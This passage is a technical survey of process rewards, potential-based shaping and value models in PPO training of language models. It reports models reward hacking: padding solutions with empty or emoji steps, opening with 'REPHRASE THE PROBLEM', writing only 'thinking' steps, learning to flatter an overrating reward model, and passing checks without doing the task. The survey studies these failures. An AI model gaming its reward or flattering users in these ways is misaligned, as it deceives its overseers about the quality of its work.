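This is Monte Carlo learning, like TCRM's lookahead loss. The continuation policy is the model that wrote the solutions. The margin $m$, set to 5, pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful prefixes further apart. In the earlier example, this loss would penalise the model that changes only the first step if the data included sound openings with both successful and unsuccessful endings.

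The table compares reward models trained from two sizes of Qwen3. Reranking is the average accuracy in choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to math problems from two sets. Gao and colleagues classify Q-RM as an explicit reward model.

| Reward model | ProcessBench, 0.6B | Reranking, 0.6B | ProcessBench, 8B | Reranking, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 25.4 | 25.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
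| Q-RM | 38.2 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |

On the small model, supervising every prefix greatly improves error finding and modestly improves reranking. On the larger model, the gain in error finding shrinks to about three points and the gain in reranking almost disappears. The reranking solutions came from the same model as the training data, while ProcessBench solutions have a different format. Gao and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a model trained on totals learns features of the format.

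The best weighting of prefixes depends on the task. Giving early prefixes more weight raised the small model's ProcessBench score to 40.1, and giving late ones more weight lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting worked better for reranking on MATH problems, scoring 46.5 against 43.1 for early weighting. Reranking depends on how a solution ends, and late prefixes are more informative about that.

For their ProcessBench results, Gao and colleagues score each step by adding up the log-ratios within it, a sum that the loss doesn't train directly. This doesn't quite fit their description of the method as a way to use scores exactly as they were trained. Scoring each step by the running total up to its end, as in the earlier method, lowers the small IPVRM's result from 39.1 to 32.1.

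### Score differences and reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the advantage of a token is the change in the running sum, which is that token's log-ratio times $\beta$. Gao and colleagues caution that this is neither a difference in probability nor an unbiased estimate of the later return. The loss trains the average $\bar v(t)$, while the running sum is $t$ times that average. If the average stays at 2, the success score $\sigma(2)$ stays at 88% and a true advantage would be zero, but this method gives every token an advantage of 2. If the average falls from 2 to 1.99 at token 101, the success score falls slightly and a true advantage would be negative, but the token's computed advantage is $101 \times 1.99 - 100 \times 2 = +0.99$.

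Their training procedure reduces this issue by standardising the changes across several solutions to the same problem. In a test with 2,500 candidate tokens, the raw change correlated at only 0.02 with whether one sampled continuation succeeded. Even a perfect advantage estimate would correlate weakly with a single outcome, because one token rarely decides a long solution, but the result still gives little reason to treat the changes as forecasts.

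One pass through the two models gives the log-ratio for every possible next token, whereas an explicit reward model usually has to process each candidate separately. Distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL) uses this to update the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy did not choose, as well as the one it did. To limit errors, it considers only tokens that the policy gives a probability of at least 0.1. On average, 1.33 tokens per position qualify, so there is often no other token to update.

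The baseline was GRPO, an algorithm that scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. The table shows the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of math problems. Its average was 11.6 before reinforcement learning.

| Source of token-level scores | GRPO | DistRL |
|---|---|---|
| None (final answers only) | 14.5 | – |
| DPO | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 13.3 | 14.7 |
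| IPVRM | 16.3 | 16.7 |

Under GRPO, training with token-level scores from the two older methods gave worse results than training without token-level scores. IPVRM's scores improved results, and DistRL added another 0.4 points. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 33.5 with rewards for final answers only to 36.3 with IPVRM, and to 37.7 with both IPVRM and DistRL.

Supervising prefixes accounts for only part of this gain. Gao and colleagues also keep retraining the reward model on new solutions during reinforcement learning, with two adjustments. They give more weight to the rarer outcome on each problem, and they add the log-odds of the policy's success rate on that problem to the score. The second adjustment lets the starting value differ between problems, which a log-ratio can't represent. Under DistRL, replacing the older method with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7 to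 15.4, and the two adjustments raised it to 16.7.

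## Turning value estimates into step rewards

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards in an episode. A value already estimates such a sum, so giving it as a reward after every step counts the same expected success repeatedly.

In the two-branch example, the value after the sound step is 0.9. If the model then restates the problem, its chance of success stays at 0.9, so the restatement earns another 0.9, as does every restatement after it. The sound step followed by a correct answer earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, while the flawed step followed by ten padding steps and a wrong answer earns 11 × 0.2 = 2.2. Discounting limits the total but doesn't remove the incentive to pad, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ endless padding at 0.9 per step is worth 90.

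The same scores cause no problem when a program uses them only to choose among next steps from a single prefix, because it never adds them up.

### Paying for the change in value

Rewarding each step only for the change in value fixes this problem. The sound step and the correct answer then receive the gains worked out earlier, +0.28 and +0.10, and each padding step receives 0. The total is 1 minus the starting value of 0.62, or 0.38, regardless of the solution's length. In the padded wrong solution, the flawed step receives −0.42, the padding 0 and the wrong answer −0.20, for a total of −0.62.

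This repair is a case of potential-based shaping, which also appeared in the token-level analysis of DPO. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes which policy is best. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, whether or not it is an accurate value. With discounting, the shaped reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If $\Phi$ is an estimate of the value, this is the TD error. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the shaped rewards over an episode that ends at time $T$:

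$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=G_0+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The theorem requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end of an episode, which removes the middle term on the right. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero as long as $\Phi$ is bounded. The only potential left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions can't affect. Every policy's expected return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

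The argument works from any state. Shaping lowers both $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in some task.

The proof doesn't require $\Phi$ to be accurate. Suppose a bad value model swaps the two branches, assigning 0.2 to the sound step and 0.9 to the flawed one. The sound step now gets −0.42 and the correct answer that follows gets +0.80, so the total is still 0.38. The flawed step gets +0.28 and the wrong answer gets −0.90, so that total is still −0.62. A bad potential can mislead the agent until the episode ends and slow learning a great deal, but it can't give a worse policy a higher total reward than a better one.

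The end condition is easier to break than it looks. A program might score the finished response with the same network and reward that last change in addition to rewarding a correct answer. The total reward then includes the network's score for the finished response. If the rewards for changes in score have a weight of 2, a wrong answer that the network scores at 0.9 gets 1.8, while a correct answer that it scores at 0.3 gets only 1.6, leaving out the constant for the start. The condition also applies to responses that reach the length limit. If the potential stays at 0.9 there, a model that takes the sound step and then rambles until it reaches the limit keeps its +0.28, which is as much as it would get on average by finishing.

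### Repetition in language-model training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a language model learned to increase its reward by writing longer solutions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with PPO, using a reward for correct final answers plus a process reward model's score after every step. The process reward model was trained on hard labels based on eight continuations, as in Math-Shepherd.

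The model's solutions grew longer and the steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one case, the problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution began with generic steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and ended with steps such as "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. Its total return was 146. The process reward model correctly gave the late steps low scores, but any positive score still increased the return. In the paper's main training runs, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so about 40 steps at 0.13 added more to the return than solving the problem.

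The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, both when the model always picks the most probable token and when it samples.

| Reward added to the correct-answer reward | Most probable tokens | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Outcome reward model's score | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Process scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Process scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
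| Process scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Process scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The outcome reward model didn't help, presumably because training already had the exact check that the model imitates. Standardising the process scores only delayed the collapse, with performance falling from 29.7 after two passes to 12.4 after five. A fixed penalty per step also failed. When Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with lines like "Step done.", its total after the penalty was still higher than the original's.

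Their first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(\text{score}_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clip gives good steps zero reward and bad steps a negative reward, so padding can't increase the total. But if the scores are values, Clip also penalises correct steps on hard problems. These penalties add up, so a long correct proof could receive less total reward than a quick guess.

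Delta gives each step a reward equal to its process reward model score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives only the reward for the answer. The process rewards therefore sum to the first step's score, which is at most 1. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the sign is reversed and the total is not constant, since the policy chooses its first step. In principle, the policy could increase its reward by choosing a first step that the process reward model overrates.

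The return from any later step is also just that step's score plus the reward for the answer. Delta therefore credits each step once with its own score and ignores the scores of later steps, which is enough to stop the padding.

The two remedies made training stable, but the gain over rewarding correct answers alone was small. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points with greedy decoding and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points with sampling.

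### When an advantage is a sound reward

Padding is the most visible problem with adding up values, but the sum can select the wrong policy even when every episode has the same length. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a two-step example. The agent first moves to state $b$ or state $c$, earning no reward. In $b$ it can then earn 1 or 0, and in $c$ it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best policy goes to $b$ and earns 1.

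Suppose the action values come from a policy $\mu$ that always makes the worse choice in $b$ and in $c$. Under $\mu$, going to $b$ is worth 0 and going to $c$ is worth 1/2. An agent that treats $\mu$'s action values or advantages as rewards then faces these totals:

| Route, with the better choice at the end | True reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
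| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With $Q^\mu$ as the reward, the agent goes to state $c$ and loses 1/3 of a point. It receives the 1/2 that the policy $\mu$ would have earned in $c$, and then a second reward for what it earns there itself. The advantage subtracts the 1/2 from that second reward.

The advantages work for any $\mu$, however bad. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy $\pi$, then

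$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that maximises the sum of the advantages also maximises the true reward. This is the shaping theorem with $V^\mu$ as the potential, because the shaped reward then averages to $A^\mu$.

What Jia and colleagues add is a bound for estimated advantages. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the estimates on the training data, and $H$ is the number of steps, the best policy under the estimates falls short of the truly best policy by at most

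$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

plus whatever the optimiser leaves unfinished. (The paper defines its error term as the mean squared error, but the proof needs the square root.) The factor $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often any policy could take some action in some state and how often the training data contain it. With ten steps, $C = 4$ and an error of 0.01, the possible loss is 0.4.

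For language models, $C$ is extremely large because some possible policy always produces one particular response, which may have a probability of one in many billions in the training data. The bound is then uninformative unless the estimates are almost perfect.

How a developer obtains the advantages therefore matters. If a network estimates $V$ and the program uses the differences between successive estimates as rewards, errors of any size cancel, provided the potential is zero at the end. If the network predicts each advantage directly, its errors can accumulate, as they did for the van that drove back and forth. For example, if it predicts +0.02 instead of 0 for each padding step, fifty such steps add up to the same reward as a correct answer.

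The same paper's main theorem bears on whether step-level rewards are necessary. It shows that a learner given only the total reward of each episode can fit step rewards that add up to those totals, and that the extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the number of steps. But the bound depends on how well the data cover single states, and it is useful mainly when many episodes pass through the same ones. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance for text generation, where the states are prefixes. Two different prefixes never lead to the same later prefix, as we saw with TD learning, so covering every prefix is as hard as covering every response.

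### Measuring progress with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, also reward the change in value, but they measure it under a different policy from the one in training. They call the policy in training the base policy, $\pi$, and the other one the prover, $\mu$. Their update makes a step more or less likely according to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + c\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $c$ is a weight. The first term comes from the final answer, and the second is the step's progress under the prover.

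If the prover were the base policy itself, the second term would add nothing, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ rank the possible next steps in the same way and so push the policy in the same direction. On hard problems, this direction is also hard to detect, since a policy that nearly always fails has advantages close to zero.

A very strong prover is no better. If it can finish the solution correctly from any prefix, even one with mistakes, no step changes its success rate. The useful provers have intermediate strength. Setlur and colleagues suggest a best-of-K policy, which samples $K$ solutions from the base policy and succeeds if at least one is correct. Its success rate follows the same formula as hard labels, $1-(1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the base policy's success rate.

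The table shows the difference between the values such provers assign to a sound step and a flawed one. In the hard problem, the base policy succeeds 5% of the time after the sound step and 1% after the flawed one. The other column uses the original model from the two-branch example, which succeeds 90% of the time after the sound step and 20% after the flawed one.

| Prover | Gap on the hard problem | Gap in the two-branch example |
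|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Best of 4 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Best of 32 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Best of 256 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The best prover depends on how hard the problem is for the base policy, and no single $K$ suits both columns. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Gao and colleagues had in effect used a best-of-8 prover, because hard labels from eight continuations estimate success under a best-of-8 policy. Their prover used a 7-billion-parameter model, which was larger than some of the models they trained.

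Setlur and colleagues also offer a theorem about which provers help. According to it, the improvement from one small update is at least proportional to the sum of two quantities. One is how much the prover's advantages vary among the steps the base policy might take. The other is how well they agree with the base policy's own advantages. Their proof reverses the sign of a term, however, and a direct calculation for a small step size $\alpha$ and $c = 1$ gives

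$$\Delta V \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\pi(s,a)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second is the prover's entire immediate contribution. The prover has to rank the steps as the base policy does, and it helps more if it separates them more clearly. With two possible steps, each term is proportional to a product of gaps between the steps' values. On the hard problem, a best-of-32 prover contributes 0.04 × 0.53, about 13 times the 0.04 × 0.04 that the base policy gets from its own advantages.

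This supports the paper's practical advice, including its claim that a weak prover can improve a stronger policy, but it makes agreement between the prover and the base policy more important than the published theorem does. A prover whose strengths differ from the base policy's can push the update toward a worse method. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 95% of the time by algebra and 60% by geometry, while the prover manages 20% and 90%. With $c = 1$, algebra scores 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 and geometry 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, apart from a constant. The update favours geometry, although the base policy is much better at algebra.

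Setlur and colleagues cite the shaping theorem as a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But the theorem applies when the agent sums the shaping rewards over the rest of the episode, and this update credits each step only with its own progress. If the update also included later progress, the prover's values would cancel and leave the final score minus a constant, so the prover would not affect the average direction of the update. Leaving out later progress gives the method its benefit but also removes the guarantee.

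Training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with progress rewards took a sixth as many iterations to reach the same accuracy as training it on outcomes alone. Final accuracy was about 7 points higher for both this model and the 9-billion-parameter one. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and the policy being trained soon outperformed it.

Scoring every step takes extra work, so computation during reinforcement learning fell by a factor of about 2.4 rather than six. Training the progress model took roughly ten times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. For search, the paper's abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times better compute efficiency than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. A section heading gives 5 to 10 times, but the appendix on computation repeats the lower range.

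When the step reward was the prover's action value $Q^\mu$ instead of its advantage $A^\mu$, the model learned to open every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Three of the four sample solutions in the paper end with a wrong answer. One of them correctly sets up the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 but then gives 104,005 instead of 12,650. According to the paper, $Q^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ would produce the same update here with exact averages over all possible steps. But training uses samples, and under a strong prover $Q^\mu$ gives an empty step a large positive reward each time it occurs, while $A^\mu$ gives it roughly zero.

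### Paying for the worst step or the correct prefix

Some methods avoid the sum without using differences. *Stop Summation* (2025) defines the return from a step as the lowest process reward among that step and all later ones:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n)$$

If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the ordinary return from the first step is their sum, 2.6, while the minimum is 0.2. Another step with a score of 0.9 would raise the sum to 3.5 but leave the minimum unchanged. A return defined as the minimum also stays within the range of a single score, which makes it easier for a value model to predict. To use standard algorithms, the method transforms the step rewards so that their sum equals the original minimum.

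In the paper's training example, the sum made "thinking" steps more likely because they scored well, and made incorrect solution steps less likely. The model eventually wrote only thinking steps and never solved the problem. With the minimum, all steps became less likely, and the first incorrect step lost the most probability.

Taking the minimum step score works well when the scores measure whether each step is correct, since one invalid step invalidates a proof. It works less well for value estimates because it still penalises a mistake after the solution has corrected it, as a product of step scores does. Extra steps can also lower the minimum but never raise it, which encourages the model to write fewer steps.

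*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution. A correct solution earns 1, while a wrong one earns a single smaller bonus at the end of its correct prefix or somewhat before, so the tokens after that point get no credit. Padding the prefix doesn't increase the bonus. Finding the first error is exactly the task ProcessBench tests, and it doesn't require the model's scores to be meaningful as quantities.

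Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. They also tried to complete solutions from these correct prefixes on 30 competition problems. For eight problems, all 32 full attempts had failed, but at least one correct prefix led to a solution within 32 continuations. Extra attempts may explain part of this result, because a problem with many failed attempts got 32 new tries for each prefix, and some of those might have succeeded from scratch. Still, they report higher accuracy with their method than with final-answer rewards or averaged step scores on several math benchmarks.

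### Matching successful episodes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward an agent for being where successful episodes have been. Let $\hat w^+_h(s,a)$ be the share of past successes that had state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, and $\hat w^-_h(s,a)$ the same share among failures. The reward is

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat w^+_h(s,a)}{\hat w^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

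where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. In the two-branch example, 87% of the original model's successes contain the sound step but only 16% of its failures do, so the logarithm is +1.71. For the flawed step it is −1.88. With many possible states, a classifier that learns to tell successful episodes from failed ones supplies the ratio.

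Tsao and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of success. If success is out of reach from the current state, no successful episode can have passed through that state at that step, so every remaining step earns the minimum, $-\lambda\beta$. If success is still within reach, a successful continuation earns 1 for succeeding and at least $-\lambda\beta$ for each step, so it always earns at least 1 more than making a move that puts success out of reach.

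This guarantee is narrower than the shaping theorem. It identifies policies that succeed whenever success is possible, but the bonuses can change the ranking of policies that sometimes fail, as real policies do. The proof also uses exact counts, which a classifier only approximates.

The bonus compares each step with the average episode, not with the step before, so a padding step after the sound step would earn about $+1.71\lambda$ again. The proof avoids this problem because all its episodes have the same length. After a success, the agent waits in a final state until time runs out, and it collects the maximum bonus there because failed episodes never reach that state. A language model that stopped after its answer would miss those bonuses. Text generation has deterministic transitions, but if every response had to run to the same length, developers would have to pay for the unused part.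 Tsao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

They make two arguments against rewards based on the probability of success, an approach they associate with work on language models. One argument is practical. Estimating that probability by sampling requires restarting from the same state many times, which a robot can't do at will. A language model can, so this objection doesn't apply to text.

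The other concerns the form of the reward. When they trained the classifier on successes and failures in their natural proportions, its output was in effect a success probability. Training on equal numbers of each did slightly better on average, and on three of seven tasks the agent improved properly only with equal numbers. With exact estimates, the log-odds from the two versions differ only by a constant. The log-odds of a 0.9 chance of success are 2.20, and subtracting the log-odds of the overall success rate of 0.62 gives the same 1.71 as training on equal numbers. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes nothing unless the clip takes effect. The improvement therefore probably comes from how well the classifier learns when nearly all the early episodes are failures. None of these tests rewarded the agent for the change in success probability, so they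 are not evidence against doing so.

All the experiments used robot arms, in simulation and on three real tasks. With a large pretrained robot policy, the method needed about half as many steps as training on outcomes alone to reach 90% success. On the real arm, it exceeded 80% success on all three tasks, while training on outcomes alone failed to improve the policy on two of them.

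## The reward model and the value model in policy-gradient training

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) rewards the policy only for the finished response. It uses the value model to judge whether the score was better or worse than expected, and does not add value estimates to the reward. An error in the reward model changes what the policy learns to do, while an error in the value model may only make learning noisier or may do as much harm as a reward error, depending on how the algorithm combines the estimates.

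### One PPO update

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages become less likely. PPO repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and outputs a score at the last token. For problems with known answers, a program usually supplies this score.
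3. The value model outputs an estimate, $\hat V(s_t)$, for every prefix of every response.
4. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the score and the estimates into an advantage for each token.
5. The program updates the policy using these advantages.
6. The program updates the value model to bring its estimates closer to the returns.

In the fourth step, GAE adds up TD errors. With no discounting, the formula is

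$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \lambda^{k-t}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k)$$

Suppose that in the two-branch example, the original model opens with the sound step but gets the wrong answer. An accurate value model outputs 0.62 for the prompt and 0.9 after the sound step, and the final score is 0. The TD errors are therefore +0.28 and −0.90, and the advantages depend on $\lambda$ as follows:

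| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | +0.28 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Rest of the solution | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the sound step is penalized for a later failure. But the solution succeeds nine times in ten, and the step then gets +0.38, so its average over many responses is +0.28, the true advantage. At $\lambda = 0$, a single response gives the true advantage, but only because the estimate of 0.9 is right.

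PPO usually makes several small updates from one batch. In Nikulkov's experiments, for example, a batch had 1,024 responses and each update used 256 of them. To keep the policy from moving too far on the same noisy advantages, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the response. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

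where the clip keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a positive advantage can raise the probability of the sound step from 0.6 to about 0.72. Beyond that point the expression stops growing, so there is no further gain until the next batch.

### What a reward error changes

Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, $R(x,y) + e(x,y)$. Training then maximises

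$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e(x,y)]$$

The reward model's average error depends on the policy, which can increase it by writing more of the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose an honest answer deserves a reward of 1 and a flattering one deserves 0.6. If the reward model scores the honest answer correctly but gives the flattering one 1.2, the policy with the highest expected score always flatters. A better value model or more training only helps the policy reach that result. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless, because it doesn't change the differences between their scores.

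Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

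$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse by the gold standard. Larger proxy models gave better results.

A program that checks answers removes many of these errors, but an agent may still find a way to pass the check without doing the task.

### What a value error changes

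At $\lambda = 1$, the TD errors add up to the final score minus the value of the current prefix:

$$\hat A_t = R(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The value estimate is then only a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the score. It depends on the prefix but not on the token that comes next. Its average contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat V(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = \hat V(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = \hat V(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

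The first equality holds because $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result is zero for any baseline, however inaccurate.

The baseline does affect the variance. Suppose the policy in the two-branch example has a single weight, the log-odds of choosing the sound step. The gradient from one response is then 0.4 times the advantage if the model chose the sound step, and −0.6 times the advantage if it chose the flawed one. The table compares three baselines at $\lambda = 1$.

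| Baseline | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (the true value) | 0.168 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.586 |

With a baseline of 2, which is higher than any possible score, the gradient estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is 16 times as large as with the true value as the baseline. An equally precise update therefore takes about 16 times as many responses.

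Below $\lambda = 1$, value estimates for later prefixes also enter the advantage. Let the value model's estimate be $\hat V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, with no error after the end of the response. Each later error $e(s_k)$ appears in two neighbouring TD errors, with a plus sign in $\delta_{k-1}$ and a minus sign in $\delta_k$. Collecting these terms gives

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{true}} - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \lambda^{k-t-1}\, e(s_k)$$

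where $\hat A_t^{\text{true}}$ is what GAE would compute from the true values. That term gives the correct gradient on average for any $\lambda$. The term $-e(s_t)$ is a baseline error and averages out. The last sum is different because the choice of token affects which prefixes come later. It therefore biases the gradient, unless $\lambda = 1$ or the errors happen to balance. At $\lambda = 1$ it vanishes for the same reason that shaping potentials cancel.

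For instance, suppose the value model estimates 0.1 after the sound step instead of 0.9, and correctly estimates 0.2 after the flawed one. At $\lambda = 0$, the flawed step gets the higher advantage, and the policy learns to avoid the sound step. The value error therefore affects the policy as a reward error would. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise. At $\lambda = 1$, the same error would not bias the choice of the first step.

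The weights in the last sum add up to $1 - \lambda^{T-t-1}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this total is only 0.05 for the first step of the two-branch example, but more than 0.99 for a token 100 places from the end. An accurate value model therefore matters much more for long responses if developers keep $\lambda$ at 0.95.

### Why value models started as reward models

PPO needs value estimates from the first update, so developers have to initialize the value model from an existing network. In RLHF they commonly used a copy of the reward model, which already turns text into a single number. They also kept the usual GAE setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, which came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks rewards accumulate throughout an episode, so the returns are noisy and reducing the variance is worth some bias.

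Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this combination failed on math problems that need long chains of reasoning. As training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy on held-out problems fell. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer, so it did not favor short responses. The team plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were more inflated for earlier tokens.

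A value model copied from a reward model can start low and rise along the response, even when the chance of success stays the same. One explanation is that the reward model is trained only on the last token of a finished response, so it tends to give lower scores to earlier prefixes because they are less complete. Each rise in value produces a positive TD error, and early tokens have more of these errors ahead of them.

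This is compatible with Nikulkov's finding that a standard reward model's outputs midway through two responses are nearly useless for choosing between them, because comparing responses at their midpoints can't reveal a rise that all responses share.

However, inflated advantages for early tokens can't fully explain the shorter responses. An error that raises the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount averages out like any other baseline error, so only an error that favours some tokens over others changes the policy's behaviour on average. Low values for incomplete text can favour finishing over continuing whenever the model chooses between them.

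Suppose a model can answer now and be right 50% of the time, or spend 100 more tokens checking its work and be right 70% of the time. The value model assigns 0.2 to every prefix during the check, because the response looks incomplete. At $\lambda = 1$, answering now gets an average target of 0.5 and checking gets 0.7, so the policy learns to check. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score has a weight of only about 0.006 in the target for checking, so that target is about 0.20 and the policy learns to answer immediately.

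### How VC-PPO and VAPO corrected the estimates

Yuan and colleagues' method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. Before the main training run, a fixed policy writes responses, and the value model learns to predict their actual final scores. The team continues this value pretraining until the predictions stop improving. One measure they watch is the explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for:

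$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Even a perfect value model usually scores below 1 on this measure. In the two-branch example, it scores 0.5 after the first step because the rest of the solution is still uncertain.

VC-PPO's other change is to train the value model with $\lambda = 1$, which is Monte Carlo learning, during the main run. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, in the target for a prefix 200 tokens earlier. Nearly all the rest of the target comes from the value model's own estimates for the next few dozen tokens. The score can still influence early prefixes over many updates, as it does in TD(0), but by then the policy has changed. VC-PPO keeps $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages to reduce their variance.

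Yuan and colleagues argue that using an arbitrary value function to compute the policy's advantages adds no bias to the gradient. Their derivation removes the baseline but leaves value estimates for later prefixes in the formula, so the claim holds only if the policy uses $\lambda = 1$ or the estimates are accurate. Using separate settings of $\lambda$ for the policy and the value function helps by making the estimates more accurate, but the policy still depends on them.

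VC-PPO scored 49.0 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while ordinary PPO scored 5.6. Yuan and colleagues report that both changes were essential to this result.

*VAPO* (2025), a later paper from the same company, ByteDance, keeps these changes and also adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between bias and variance. For all but very short responses, the final score's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, which later researchers used, the weight is 51% for responses of both 200 and 20,000 tokens.

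VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 within 5,000 updates using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with about 5 for ordinary PPO. It also beat DAPO, then the best method without a value model, by more than 10 points. VAPO took some of its other techniques from DAPO, so those don't explain the gap between the two. But VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which may explain part of the gap.

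### One frozen model in both roles

VC-PPO corrects a value model that began as an ordinary reward model. Nikulkov instead used TCRM, the reward model trained to predict the final score from every prefix, as both the reward model and the value model. In one version, a single frozen network produced both the final score and the value estimates throughout PPO. In another, Nikulkov kept the network frozen but added a small trainable adapter for the value estimates.

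The table gives the costs of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy on eight GPUs.

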